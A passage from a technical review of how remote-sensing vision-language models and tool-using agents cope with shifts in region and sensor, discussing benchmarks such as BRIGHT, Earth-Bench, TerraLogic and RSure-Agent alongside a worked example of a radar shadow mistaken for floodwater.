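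Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of shift. *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026) describes one, EarthShift, as comparing performance on paired datasets from different sources, dates, locations and sensors. According to *RSPDBench* (2026), EarthShift and similar benchmarks typically change several factors at once, which makes it hard to trace a failure to a particular fault in the images.

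### Learning from answers or from rewards

How a model is trained may affect how well it transfers. *RSGround-R1* (Huang, He and Wen, 2026) compared two training methods on the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had to draw a box around an object described in words.

**Supervised fine-tuning** gives the model a reference answer and raises the probability of each token in it. A box is a string of coordinates, and this method doesn't directly measure distance, so a box that misses by a few pixels can receive as large a penalty as one on the far side of the image.

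**Reinforcement learning** has the model write several answers of its own, and a program scores each one, for example by its overlap with the correct box. The version that Huang and colleagues use is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares the reward r_i of each answer with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

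If four attempts overlap the correct box by 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.7, the mean is 0.3. Training then makes answers like the last two more likely and those like the first two less likely.

RSGround-R1 adds three things to GRPO. The model first trains on 30,000 examples of written reasoning about positions, which a larger model produced after receiving the correct boxes. Images on which the model's attempts are poor or inconsistent then count for more in training. The third addition is a small reward for near misses, because overlap is zero for every box that doesn't touch the target:

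R = R_format + R_IoU + 0.1 · R_pos

R_pos is close to 1 near the centre of the correct box and falls smoothly with distance. For a house 20 pixels wide, a box of the same size with a 5-pixel gap between it and the house has no overlap but an R_pos of about 0.6.

The table shows the percentage of boxes with an overlap of at least 0.5. Huang and colleagues tested each model on test images from the dataset it was trained on and on two other collections, FAST-T and SOTA-T.

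| Training dataset | Method | Same dataset | FAST-T | SOTA-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIOR-RSVG | Supervised | 62.6 | 27.8 | 27.6 |
| DIOR-RSVG | GRPO | 66.7 | 36.6 | 34.6 |
| DIOR-RSVG | RSGround-R1 | 71.8 | 38.6 | 38.0 |
| VRSBench | Supervised | 61.9 | 43.7 | – |
| VRSBench | GRPO | 59.3 | 47.5 | – |
| VRSBench | RSGround-R1 | 63.7 | 49.7 | – |
| RRSIS-D | Supervised | 62.6 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| RRSIS-D | GRPO | 58.5 | 33.5 | 30.6 |
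| RRSIS-D | RSGround-R1 | 65.7 | 35.5 | 32.8 |

The results for RRSIS-D and VRSBench are the best evidence for reinforcement learning. GRPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on the familiar dataset but better on the unfamiliar ones, so its advantage on unfamiliar data can't simply come from being more accurate in general.

The difference could still come from the amount of training, because the supervised models went through the whole training set once, while GRPO used only 40% of it. A supervised model that stopped at 40% might also have adapted less closely to the training data. The comparison also lacks FAST-T and SOTA-T scores for Qwen2.5-VL-3B before fine-tuning. That model scored 37.5% on DIOR-RSVG, so if it did about as well on FAST-T, supervised fine-tuning would have made it worse there.

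Training data mattered more than the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, training on VRSBench instead of DIOR-RSVG raised the FAST-T score by 16 points, while switching from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO raised it by at most 9 points.

### A new dataset is not a new region

Huang and colleagues say that FAST-T and SOTA-T bring "significant regional and sensor shifts", but they don't break down their scores by country or sensor. The drop from 62.6% to 27.8% therefore can't be attributed to either shift. Much of it may have other causes, because a new dataset also changes the types of object, their size in the image, the style of the descriptions and how tightly the annotators drew the boxes.

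The test images may show places that also appear in the training data. Huang and colleagues made sure that no test image was used in training, and they left out SOTA-T when testing models trained on VRSBench because both datasets draw on the DOTA collection. But two datasets can still contain different photographs of the same airport.

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests across datasets in *RS-HyRe-R1*. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO, on only 1,600 examples, and added a reward for variety. Among correct attempts, those whose reasoning differs most from the others earn more. This is meant to stop the model from relying on one obvious cue. The table compares the result with supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. Scores are out of 100, and each task has its own measure.

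| Task and change of dataset | Supervised, familiar | Supervised, new | RS-HyRe-R1, familiar | RS-HyRe-R1, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around a described object (VRSBench to DIOR-RSVG) | 35.4 | 28.2 | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| Boxes around all objects of given types (NWPU VHR-10 to RSOD) | 15.9 | 17.8 | 26.0 | 23.5 |
| Answers to questions (RSVQA-LR to VRSBench) | 44.6 | 30.2 | 59.9 | 45.1 |

In the second row, the supervised model scored higher on the new dataset, RSOD, than on the familiar one. Moving to new places is unlikely to have helped it, so RSOD is probably easier. Similarly, harder questions could explain part of the losses in the other two rows.

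The third row is a weaker test than Zhou and colleagues suggest when they describe the new datasets as completely unseen. The training examples included 260 box-drawing tasks from VRSBench, so the model had already been trained on images from that collection, though not on its questions.

*OT on the Map* avoids most of these problems by splitting a single dataset by country. The labels, wording and collection method are then the same on both sides of the comparison, although resolution and season may still differ.

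### Does a wider mix of sources help?

In *More with Less*, Ailuro, Markov and colleagues (2026) studied how the variety of a model's training data affects how well it transfers. They trained InternVL3.5-8B with reinforcement learning on 80,000 examples, without changing its architecture, and gave it an outside tool for outlining objects. The examples for some kinds of task came from about a dozen datasets, and those for others from only one or two. Every 1,000 training steps, they tested the model on benchmarks that shared no images with the training data.

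Tasks with several training sources mostly kept improving. Precision at drawing boxes on GEOBench-VLM rose from 24% to 56%, and accuracy on its multiple-choice questions rose from 39% to 50%. Questions that combine street-level and satellite views had one training source, and accuracy rose only from 49.8% to 51.9% before levelling off. Questions about changes over time had two related sources. Accuracy peaked after 1,000 steps and then fell below the untrained model's on two benchmarks, from 27.4% to 23.0% on one and from 34.5% to 29.5% on the other.

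This pattern fits the idea that varied sources protect against overfitting, but two results fit it less well. On a third set of questions about change, from GEOBench-VLM, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 46.2% despite the same two sources. Captions of ordinary colour images hardly improved despite having eight sources. Ailuro and colleagues attribute this to the model already being good at them.

The tasks also differ in many ways besides their number of sources. Box drawing, for example, had a lot of room to improve, because the untrained model scored only 5.4% on one benchmark. Ailuro and colleagues call the trend suggestive, not conclusive. A controlled test would keep the task and the number of training images fixed, and draw the images from one, three or ten sources.

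Even a clear result wouldn't settle how to prepare a model for new places, because the study counts datasets, not the countries they cover. Ten datasets of European and American cities would count as ten sources.

### BRIGHT: disasters left out of training

*BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025, *Earth System Science Data*) presents a dataset that closely resembles the flood example from the start of this reference. It pairs an optical image from before a disaster with a radar image from after it. The 4,246 image pairs contain 384,596 buildings and cover 14 disasters since 2020, including earthquakes, wildfires, floods, explosions and a war. Each pixel covers 0.3 to 1 metre, depending on the disaster. Experts aligned the images in each pair by hand, leaving an average error of about one pixel.

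The task is to map every building as intact, damaged or destroyed. The main score is the overlap (IoU) between the predicted and correct areas, averaged over these three classes and the background. The seven models tested are specialised mapping networks, not VLMs, so the results show how hard the shift is but not how an agent would handle it.

In the standard test, each disaster supplies 70% of its image pairs for training and 20% for testing. In the transfer test, the models train on 13 disasters and map the one left out. A third version adds one labelled image pair from the new disaster for training and another for choosing the best version of the model. The scores of DamageFormer, which had the highest average in the standard test, were as follows, in per cent:

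| Disaster | In training | Left out | Left out, one labelled pair added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano, Goma (2021) | 61.6 | 55.9 | 59.9 |
| Volcano, La Palma (2021) | 64.3 | 32.3 | 37.6 |
| Wildfire, Hawaii (2023) | 60.8 | 31.6 | 50.6 |
| Earthquake, Les Cayes (2021) | 41.8 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Hurricane, Acapulco (2023) | 50.8 | 27.5 | 32.9 |
| Average of all 14 | 52.3 | 37.5 | 42.5 |

The type of disaster isn't enough to predict how well a model will transfer. Goma and La Palma are both volcanic eruptions, but leaving out Goma lowered the score by 6 points, while leaving out La Palma lowered it by 32.

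A model could score 37.5% on left-out disasters while recognising very little damage. Intact buildings make up 82.8% of the building area in the whole dataset, so a map that outlined every building perfectly but labelled them all intact would score (100 + 82.8 + 0 + 0) / 4, or about 46%. This isn't an exact baseline for the averages in the table, because the share of intact buildings varies between disasters.

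Part of the drop comes from the neighbouring-tile problem described earlier, since in the standard test the model trains on other images of the same disaster area. The two tests also use different sets of images from each disaster.

Chen, Song and colleagues found that radar brightness for damaged and destroyed buildings differed between disasters, even those of the same type. They suggest that the town's layout, the building materials and the radar's angle may explain this. The label "damaged" also includes both buildings missing part of their roof and buildings surrounded by water or mud. Across the seven models, the overlap for damaged buildings averaged about 50% in the flood and about 5% in the eruptions, perhaps because radar shows water around a house more clearly than a hole in its roof.

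Adapting another network, DeepLabV3+, with unlabelled images from the new disaster changed its average score by between −2.4 and +0.7 points across five standard methods. A single labelled pair raised DeepLabV3+'s average by 3.2 points and DamageFormer's by 5.

### Two new disasters in 2026

A public competition repeated the test on two disasters from 2025, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level*. Teams had to outline and label each building separately, and were scored on mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1.

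The team that led on familiar disasters scored 0.513 on them but 0.069 on the new ones, where the winner scored 0.182. Rankings on the familiar and new disasters correlated at only 0.35, so a good score on the first was a poor guide to performance on the second. These results partly reflect the competition's rules, which let teams submit up to 20 attempts a day on the familiar test and adjust their models to it.

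The second-placed team had anticipated the problem and held out whole disasters during development. Its score fell from 0.267 on an ordinary split to 0.148 on the held-out disasters, a much smaller drop than the leader's.

The proportions of damage also changed (label shift). In California, 65% of the buildings in the test were destroyed, whereas destroyed buildings made up 6.5% of the building area in the original dataset. The training data included two wildfires, yet only the winning entry scored above 0.1 on the Californian one. The winners identified the type of disaster from the images, adjusted their thresholds for each class, retrained on their model's most confident labels for the new images, and combined several models. These steps raised their score from 0.110 to 0.182.

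Chen, Huang and colleagues point out that the two new disasters differ from the old ones in sensor and season as well as place. The competition therefore measures what a relief team would experience, but it can't show how much of the loss comes from each change.

### Do the two losses add up?

A two-by-two design would separate them. Researchers test one model in familiar and new places, with a familiar and a new sensor. Suppose that a model trained on optical images gets these percentages of questions right:

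| | Optical (familiar) | Radar (new) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar places | 80 | 65 |
| New places | 70 | ? |

Radar alone costs 15 points and new places alone cost 10. If the losses add up, the model will score 55% on radar images of new places. A score of 40% would mean that the two changes reinforce each other, perhaps because the model can use its knowledge of a town's layout to make sense of an unfamiliar radar image only when it knows that kind of town. A score of 65% would mean that they overlap, with many of the same questions failing for either reason. The measure is

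interaction = (a_new,optical − a_new,radar) − (a_familiar,optical − a_familiar,radar)

which gives 0, +15 and −10 points in the three cases.

This formula largely avoids the problem that new places may be harder. Each bracket compares two sensors on the same places, so difficulty that affects both sensors equally cancels out. Steeper hills in the new places, for example, would still affect the result, because they distort radar images more than optical ones.

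Guessing can hide an interaction in which a new sensor and a new place make each other's effects worse. If switching to radar alone cut a model's score from 80% to 40%, and new places alone cut it to 45%, adding the two losses would predict a score of 5% with both changes. On questions with four options, the model would still get about 25% right by guessing, so the losses would seem to overlap. The test also has to be large. With 500 separate questions for each of the four combinations of sensor and place, the 95% interval for the interaction is about 8 points either way, and testing only a few places adds more uncertainty.

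BRIGHT supplies parts of this table. For five of the disasters, Chen, Song and colleagues also had optical images taken after the disaster. When these disasters were in the training data, DamageFormer scored 69.8% with an optical later image, 65.6% with a radar one and 70.8% with both. Using radar instead of optical images lowered the score by 4.2 points, while leaving a disaster out of the training data lowered scores by an average of 14.8 points.

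Those two losses can't simply be added, because the first covers five disasters scored together and the second is an average over 14 scored separately. The models had also trained on radar, so it wasn't a new sensor for them. The 4.2-point loss reflects how much harder damage is to see in radar images, and perhaps also that experts had made most of the damage labels from optical images. The comparison lacks a test on a left-out disaster with an optical image taken afterwards.

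*EarthScape* (2025), a benchmark for mapping geology, comes close to this design. It compares types of input and ways of combining them when a model moves between regions that share the same labels. If each model trains on the inputs it is tested with, the comparison shows which inputs transfer best but not how a model handles a new sensor. None of these studies tests a VLM on all four combinations of familiar or new region and familiar or new sensor.

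Researchers could make a first attempt with the five disasters that have post-disaster images from both sensors. They could leave out each disaster in turn, fine-tune a VLM on optical images of the other four, and ask it which buildings are still standing in images from both sensors, in old and new places. Five disasters are too few for a precise estimate, but they could reveal a large interaction between sensor and place.

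## Do tools and longer reasoning help an agent under a shift?

Tools can help an agent with an unfamiliar sensor by turning data that its VLM can't interpret into numbers, boxes or text that it can. For example, a flood-mapping program built for radar can outline the water for a VLM trained mostly on photographs. But the new input can be as far from a tool's training data as it is from the VLM's. A detector trained on optical images will usually process a radar image without an error message and return boxes with high confidence scores, which the agent then uses in its reasoning.

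### How a radar shadow becomes a flooded road

Suppose cloud covers the village after the flood, so the relief team's agent has an optical image from before the flood and a radar image from after it. A tall tower beside the main road casts a radar shadow across the road. The agent's only water-mapping tool was trained on optical images.

1. The tool marks the shadow as water, because it is dark and fairly uniform, and reports a confidence of 0.94.
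2. The agent subtracts the old river, which it takes from the optical image. That image contains no radar shadow, so the false water remains and counts as flood.
3. The agent deletes the stretch of road under the false water.
4. The route-finding tool reports that no path to house 9 remains, which is correct for the map it received.
5. The agent writes that trucks can't reach house 9.

Every tool ran normally, and every step after the first follows logically from the one before. Thinking longer about the same results is therefore unlikely to expose the mistake, but new evidence could. A radar image taken from the same angle before the flood would show the same dark strip. A second pass with the radar pointing more steeply down would shorten the shadow. A radar tool given the building heights could mask out the shadow in step 1.

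### Tools for data that a language model can't read

Feng, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Earth-Agent*, presented at ICLR 2026, gave language models 104 tools for satellite data and tested them on Earth-Bench, a set of 248 tasks with about 13,700 images. The tasks use raw spectral data (measurements in several bands of wavelengths), products already computed from such data (such as maps of surface temperature) and ordinary colour images (RGB). The results for five of the 13 models, all from 2024 or 2025, were as follows, in per cent:

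| Model | Spectral data | Products | RGB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.0 | 75.0 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.0 | 62.5 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 38.0 | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.0 | 54.5 | 45.8 |

Across all 13 models, accuracy averaged 37% on spectral data, 42% on RGB and 53% on products. The type of data may not be the only cause of these differences, because a spectral task involves 97 images on average and an RGB task only four.

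The leading models got about 37% of the tasks right without tools, while GPT-5 got 66% right with them. However, the models without tools apparently received only the question and a folder name, so the gain comes from having any data at all as well as from the tools. When Feng and colleagues added the images for the RGB tasks, GPT-5 improved somewhat but its accuracy stayed fairly low, which suggests that the tools do more than provide access to the image.

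The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 are better evidence that tools can replace a model's own vision. Neither model could process the images itself, but with tools both came within about 5 points of GPT-5 on the RGB tasks.

The tools also limit what the agent can achieve. On RGB tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 called 89% of the tools that experts had used but got only 56% of the answers right. Feng and colleagues found cases where the agent chose the same tools as the experts but still went wrong because the detection or segmentation model returned a wrong result. The tools failed in these cases even though the images were ordinary colour images, with no change of sensor.

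Earth-Bench has no radar images. It shows that an agent can work with unfamiliar data when it has suitable tools, but it doesn't test how well the tools work on data from a new sensor or region.

### Radar and infrared tasks

*TerraLogic* (Yan, Mou and colleagues, 2026) has 545 tasks, of which 386 use optical images, 116 use radar (SAR) and 43 use infrared. A task might ask which buildings lie within a given distance of water, so the agent has to find both and then measure the distance between them. The paper's agent, HieraPlan, sorts its tools by function and sensor, and has separate models for radar and infrared images. With GPT-4o choosing the tools, HieraPlan got 25.7% of the final answers right.

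Yan and colleagues give accuracy by sensor only for optical tasks, where HieraPlan scored 29.3%. If the optical and overall accuracy figures cover all the tasks, HieraPlan got about 140 right, including about 113 optical ones. It would then have got about 27 of the 159 radar and infrared tasks right, or roughly 17%.

Longer chains of steps can't explain the lower radar figure, because every task that needs four tools uses optical images. But the two sets of images also differ in region and resolution. The radar images show Chinese cities at 3 metres per pixel, while the optical ones come from several countries in Europe and Asia at half a metre or finer. The estimate is therefore consistent with a loss from the change of sensor, but doesn't measure that loss.

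The tools may not have been tested under much of a shift either. HieraPlan's infrared detector comes from the same work as the infrared images, so the images are probably not a shift for the detector, though they may be for GPT-4o. A relief team in another country might not have a detector that matches its camera as well.

On the optical tasks, three VLMs specialised in satellite imagery scored 6 to 9%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, since HieraPlan also has a much stronger language model. GPT-4o answering directly from the images would be a fairer baseline.

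When a step fails, HieraPlan first tries another tool of the same kind. If that doesn't work, it replans the remaining steps and keeps the results it has already validated. This helps when a tool crashes or returns nothing. It is less likely to help with the radar shadow, because a tool that labels the shadow as water still returns a neat outline, which doesn't look like a failure.

### The largest gains outside optical images

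*GeoMMBench and GeoMMAgent* (Xiao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain. GeoMMBench has 1,053 multiple-choice questions about geography and satellite data, which experts wrote from textbooks, academic papers and online material. GeoMMAgent divides each question among agents that search for information, analyse the image and reason about the results, then checks its own answer. GeoMMAgent scored 88.4% on the test set, while the best model without tools, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024), scored 70.7%.

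The gain depends heavily on the type of data (scores in per cent):

| Data | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GeoMMAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Optical | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| SAR | 67.3 | 91.2 |
| Hyperspectral (many narrow wavelength bands) | 64.9 | 89.2 |
| Elevation maps | 64.7 | 94.0 |
| Thermal | 75.0 | 89.3 |
| LiDAR (laser scanning) | 77.4 | 74.2 |

This is the pattern one would expect if tools helped most with sensors that are rare in a VLM's training data. The agent gained 24 points on radar but only 4 on optical images. (The percentages imply only 28 thermal questions, so the gain there amounts to four questions, and the loss on LiDAR to two.)

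But a question about radar may not require the model to read a radar image. Many of the benchmark's pictures are diagrams, tables or plots, and one question is about the wavelength range marked on a diagram. GeoMMAgent can search Google and Wikipedia, which helps a lot with textbook knowledge, but a relief team couldn't use search to find out whether a particular road is dry. Scoring the questions about raw radar images separately would show how much of the gain comes from reading them.

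The baseline is also uncertain. GeoMMAgent reasons with Qwen-VL-Max, and the main results don't include that model on its own. GPT-5 scored 46.1%, far below the older GPT-4o at 68.5%, and was below chance on optical images. This may be because the scoring program marks as wrong any answer it can't parse. A strong recent model without tools could therefore do much better than 70.7%.

### How often does a wrong result reach the answer?

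The flooded-area example from Munir and colleagues showed how an early mistake could go uncorrected to the end, but not how often this happens. In *RSure-Agent*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted cases in which a tool ran normally but returned a result that disagreed with the reference. They used 1,229 runs of existing agents, one for each task in three benchmarks.

| Benchmark and agent | Tasks that rely on tool results | Of these, with a wrong result | Of these, with a matching wrong answer |
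|---|---|---|---|
| Earth-Bench, Earth-Agent with GPT-5 | 88.7% | 22.7% | 82.0% |
| ThinkGeo, its own agent with GPT-4o | 91.7% | 41.3% | 91.5% |
| TerraLogic, HieraPlan with GPT-4o | 88.1% | 39.8% | 93.2% |

Multiplying across the last row shows that about a third of all TerraLogic tasks ended in a wrong answer that matched a wrong tool result. That is nearly half of HieraPlan's failures. The agents rarely recovered, even though these tasks mostly used images the tools should have been able to handle.

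### Checking a result before using it

RSure-Agent inserts a check between each tool and the agent's next step. The tool must return its result with evidence, such as the sensor, the model and thresholds it used, the outlines it drew and how many pixels were valid. A program first checks for missing fields, impossible coordinates and repeated calls. The language model then compares the result with the image and the evidence, in a separate conversation that doesn't include its earlier reasoning.

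The check also uses a score for how well the tool has done on similar tasks. To calculate it, Liu and colleagues ran an agent with GPT-4o on 1,200 practice tasks and recorded 10,795 tool calls. For task type z and tool configuration v, the score is

r(z, v) = (n_valid + 1) / (n + 2)

where n is the number of past calls, and n_valid is the number that ran normally and belonged to a task with a correct final answer. If 12 of 18 calls meet that condition, the score is 13/20, or 0.65. The added 1 and 2 keep the score away from 0 and 1 when there are few calls. A detailed configuration with fewer than eight calls gets the score of a broader one, and if that also has fewer than eight, the check runs without a score.

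Counting objects with the measuring tool scored 0.975, while detecting changes between images scored 0.321. These scores depend on whether the whole task ended correctly, so they don't measure the tools' accuracy. Every valid call in a successful task counts as a success, even if it returned a wrong box that didn't affect the result. A correct call still counts against the tool if the task failed for another reason.

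After the check, the agent does one of three things:

- **Accept:** it adds the result and its evidence to the record from which it will write the answer.
- **Ask for more evidence:** it makes up to three further calls, for example with a different tool or a closer view.
- **Reject:** it discards the result and plans again.

A low score makes the check stricter, but a high score isn't enough for acceptance. In one published example, the agent has to measure the area of some small vehicles, and the segmentation tool returns 507 square metres. The check rejects this result because the outline includes a swimming pool. A more precise outline gives an area of 34 square metres, which is within the accepted range.

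Liu and colleagues compared the full agent with versions that had the same tools and limit on calls. With GPT-5, the shares of correct answers were as follows, in per cent:

| Version | ThinkGeo | Earth-Bench | TerraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 21.1 | 64.9 | 26.4 |
| Check without the reliability score | 22.5 | 66.9 | 29.7 |
| Check with the reliability score | 23.6 | 68.1 | 31.4 |

The full check adds 2.5 to 5 points, of which the reliability score contributes 1.1 to 1.7. On Earth-Bench, the score's contribution is about three tasks out of 248, so chance could explain it. The contribution is positive on all three benchmarks, which is slightly more convincing.

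The check adds fairly little overhead. On Earth-Bench, the agent used 19% more tokens and took 4% longer with the check than without it, and gained 3.2 points. Another method, which writes an answer first and then uses tools to criticise it, used 64% more tokens than the agent with no check and gained 2 points.

Many wrong tool results still pass the check. When a TerraLogic task had a wrong tool result, the agent gave a matching wrong answer 97% of the time without the check and 76% of the time with it. The two percentages cover different tasks because the check changes which tools the agent calls. In 520 tasks across the benchmarks, a result was accepted after a request for more evidence, and the agent answered 47% of these tasks correctly.

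### Does a tool's record hold for a new sensor?

The reliability score depends on the task and the tool's configuration, but has no separate entries for sensor or region. It is therefore an average over whatever images the practice tasks happened to contain:

r(z, v) = Σ P(s | z, v) · r(z, v, s)

Here s is the sensor, and P(s | z, v) is its share of the practice calls. Suppose a water-mapping tool succeeds on 90% of optical images and 50% of radar images, and 90% of the practice images were optical. Its score would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. During a cloudy week, the relief team would use the tool only on radar images, where it succeeds half the time, but the check would still receive a score of 0.86.

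Separate scores for each sensor and region would fix this in principle but leave few examples behind each score. If a tool succeeded in seven of eight calls on radar images from one country, the 95% interval for its true success rate would run from 47% to almost 100%.

Some evidence suggests that the scores transfer. Liu and colleagues calculated them with GPT-4o on tasks from two collections, then used them with GPT-5 on three other benchmarks, and accuracy rose on all three. But those results combine sensors, so the gain could come entirely from optical images. A more direct test would be to calculate the scores on optical tasks alone and apply them to TerraLogic's radar tasks.

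Comparing a tool's output with the image may also become less reliable under a shift, because the same language model does the task and the check. A model that interprets every dark patch in a radar image as water will probably approve the output of a tool that labels a shadow as water. The recorded evidence could be more useful here. If it includes the fact that the sensor is radar and the tool is a model for optical images, the agent can detect the mismatch without interpreting the image.

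### Three rounds of criticism

*Agentic Reasoning for Robust Vision Systems via Increased Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Jalaian and Bastian, 2025) presents the Visual Reasoning Agent, which relies on more reasoning instead of specialised tools. The agent combines three VLMs with QwQ-32B, a text-only reasoning model. A VLM first describes the image. QwQ drafts an answer, criticises it and writes a follow-up question, which all three VLMs answer. QwQ then revises its answer and writes another question, for three rounds in total. The VLMs don't criticise each other directly, but QwQ can detect disagreements between their answers.

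They tested the agent on 500 questions from VRSBench, 50 of each of ten types. The table shows some of the results, in per cent:

| Questions | Average of the three VLMs | Best single VLM | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 16.7 | 30.0 | 56.0 |
| Direction | 39.3 | 48.0 | 80.0 |
| Whether an object is present | 74.7 | 84.0 | 82.0 |
| All ten types | 52.8 | 57.6 | 78.8 |

The advertised gain of "up to 40%" is over the average VLM and applies only to the first two rows. The gain over all these questions was smaller, with the agent scoring 26 points higher than the average VLM and 21 points higher than the best one, LLaVA-1.5. Always using the best VLM for each type of question would have scored 64.2%, which is still below the agent's score.

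Much of the gain doesn't require several VLMs. With one VLM answering QwQ's questions, average accuracy was already 67.7%. QwQ has 32 billion parameters, while the VLMs have 7 to 12 billion, so part of the gain may come from adding a stronger model. A single VLM of similar total size, or a majority vote among the three, would be a useful comparison.

More questioning can also make answers worse. All three VLMs became less accurate at judging whether an object was present when each worked alone with QwQ, and Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 62% to 42%. Whether a detector has missed a house is the same kind of question, and QwQ can't look at the image to answer it.

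Yu and colleagues report that the full agent takes 189 minutes per task, about 124 times as long as the average VLM, which takes 1.5 minutes. A "task" here probably means a set of 50 questions, since small VLMs rarely need more than a minute for one question. If so, the VLM takes about 2 seconds per question and the agent nearly 4 minutes. A relief team might accept four minutes for one bridge, but four minutes per house might be too slow for a whole town.

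The test involves no shift, despite the word "robust" in the title. VRSBench consists of ordinary optical images, and the test doesn't compare results across sensors, regions or levels of image quality. Three VLMs trained mostly on optical images could give the same wrong reading of a radar shadow, leaving QwQ with no disagreement to investigate.

### When do extra steps help?

Extra steps help most when they give the agent new information. They gave the text-only models on Earth-Bench the contents of an image, and they gave RSure-Agent a more precise outline of the vehicles. Rereading the same evidence helps less reliably, and written reasoning lowered most models' scores on the driving questions.

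More reasoning steps can't always make up for missing data. One Earth-Bench task requires the average temperature in the Sahara from June to September, but the folder contains no images from September. RSure-Agent detected the gap, averaged the months it had and tried another method, whose inputs were also missing. It then chose the closest option, as the benchmark's rules required, and was wrong. A real user would have been better served by being told that the September images were missing.

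Longer chains also give errors more chances to accumulate. On Earth-Bench, GPT-5 got 77% of tasks right when it made 1 to 14 tool calls, but 39% when it made 15 to 20. Harder tasks need more calls, so the extra calls may not have caused the drop. On TerraLogic, all 12 language models did worse on tasks that needed at least four tools than on similar tasks with shorter chains.

Evidence from real changes of sensor is much weaker. Xiao and colleagues found larger gains on radar questions than on optical ones, but they changed the model as well as adding tools. Yan and colleagues gave their agent tools for each sensor but didn't test the same agent without them. Liu and colleagues found gains from their check in a controlled comparison, but that comparison combines all the sensors. None of these studies compares how much tools help the same agent in a familiar country and in a new one.

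The best-supported choice for the relief team is to use a tool tested on the kind of radar image it will receive, and to check the results against independent evidence. An earlier radar image of the same road would probably help more than three further rounds of discussion about the dark strip.
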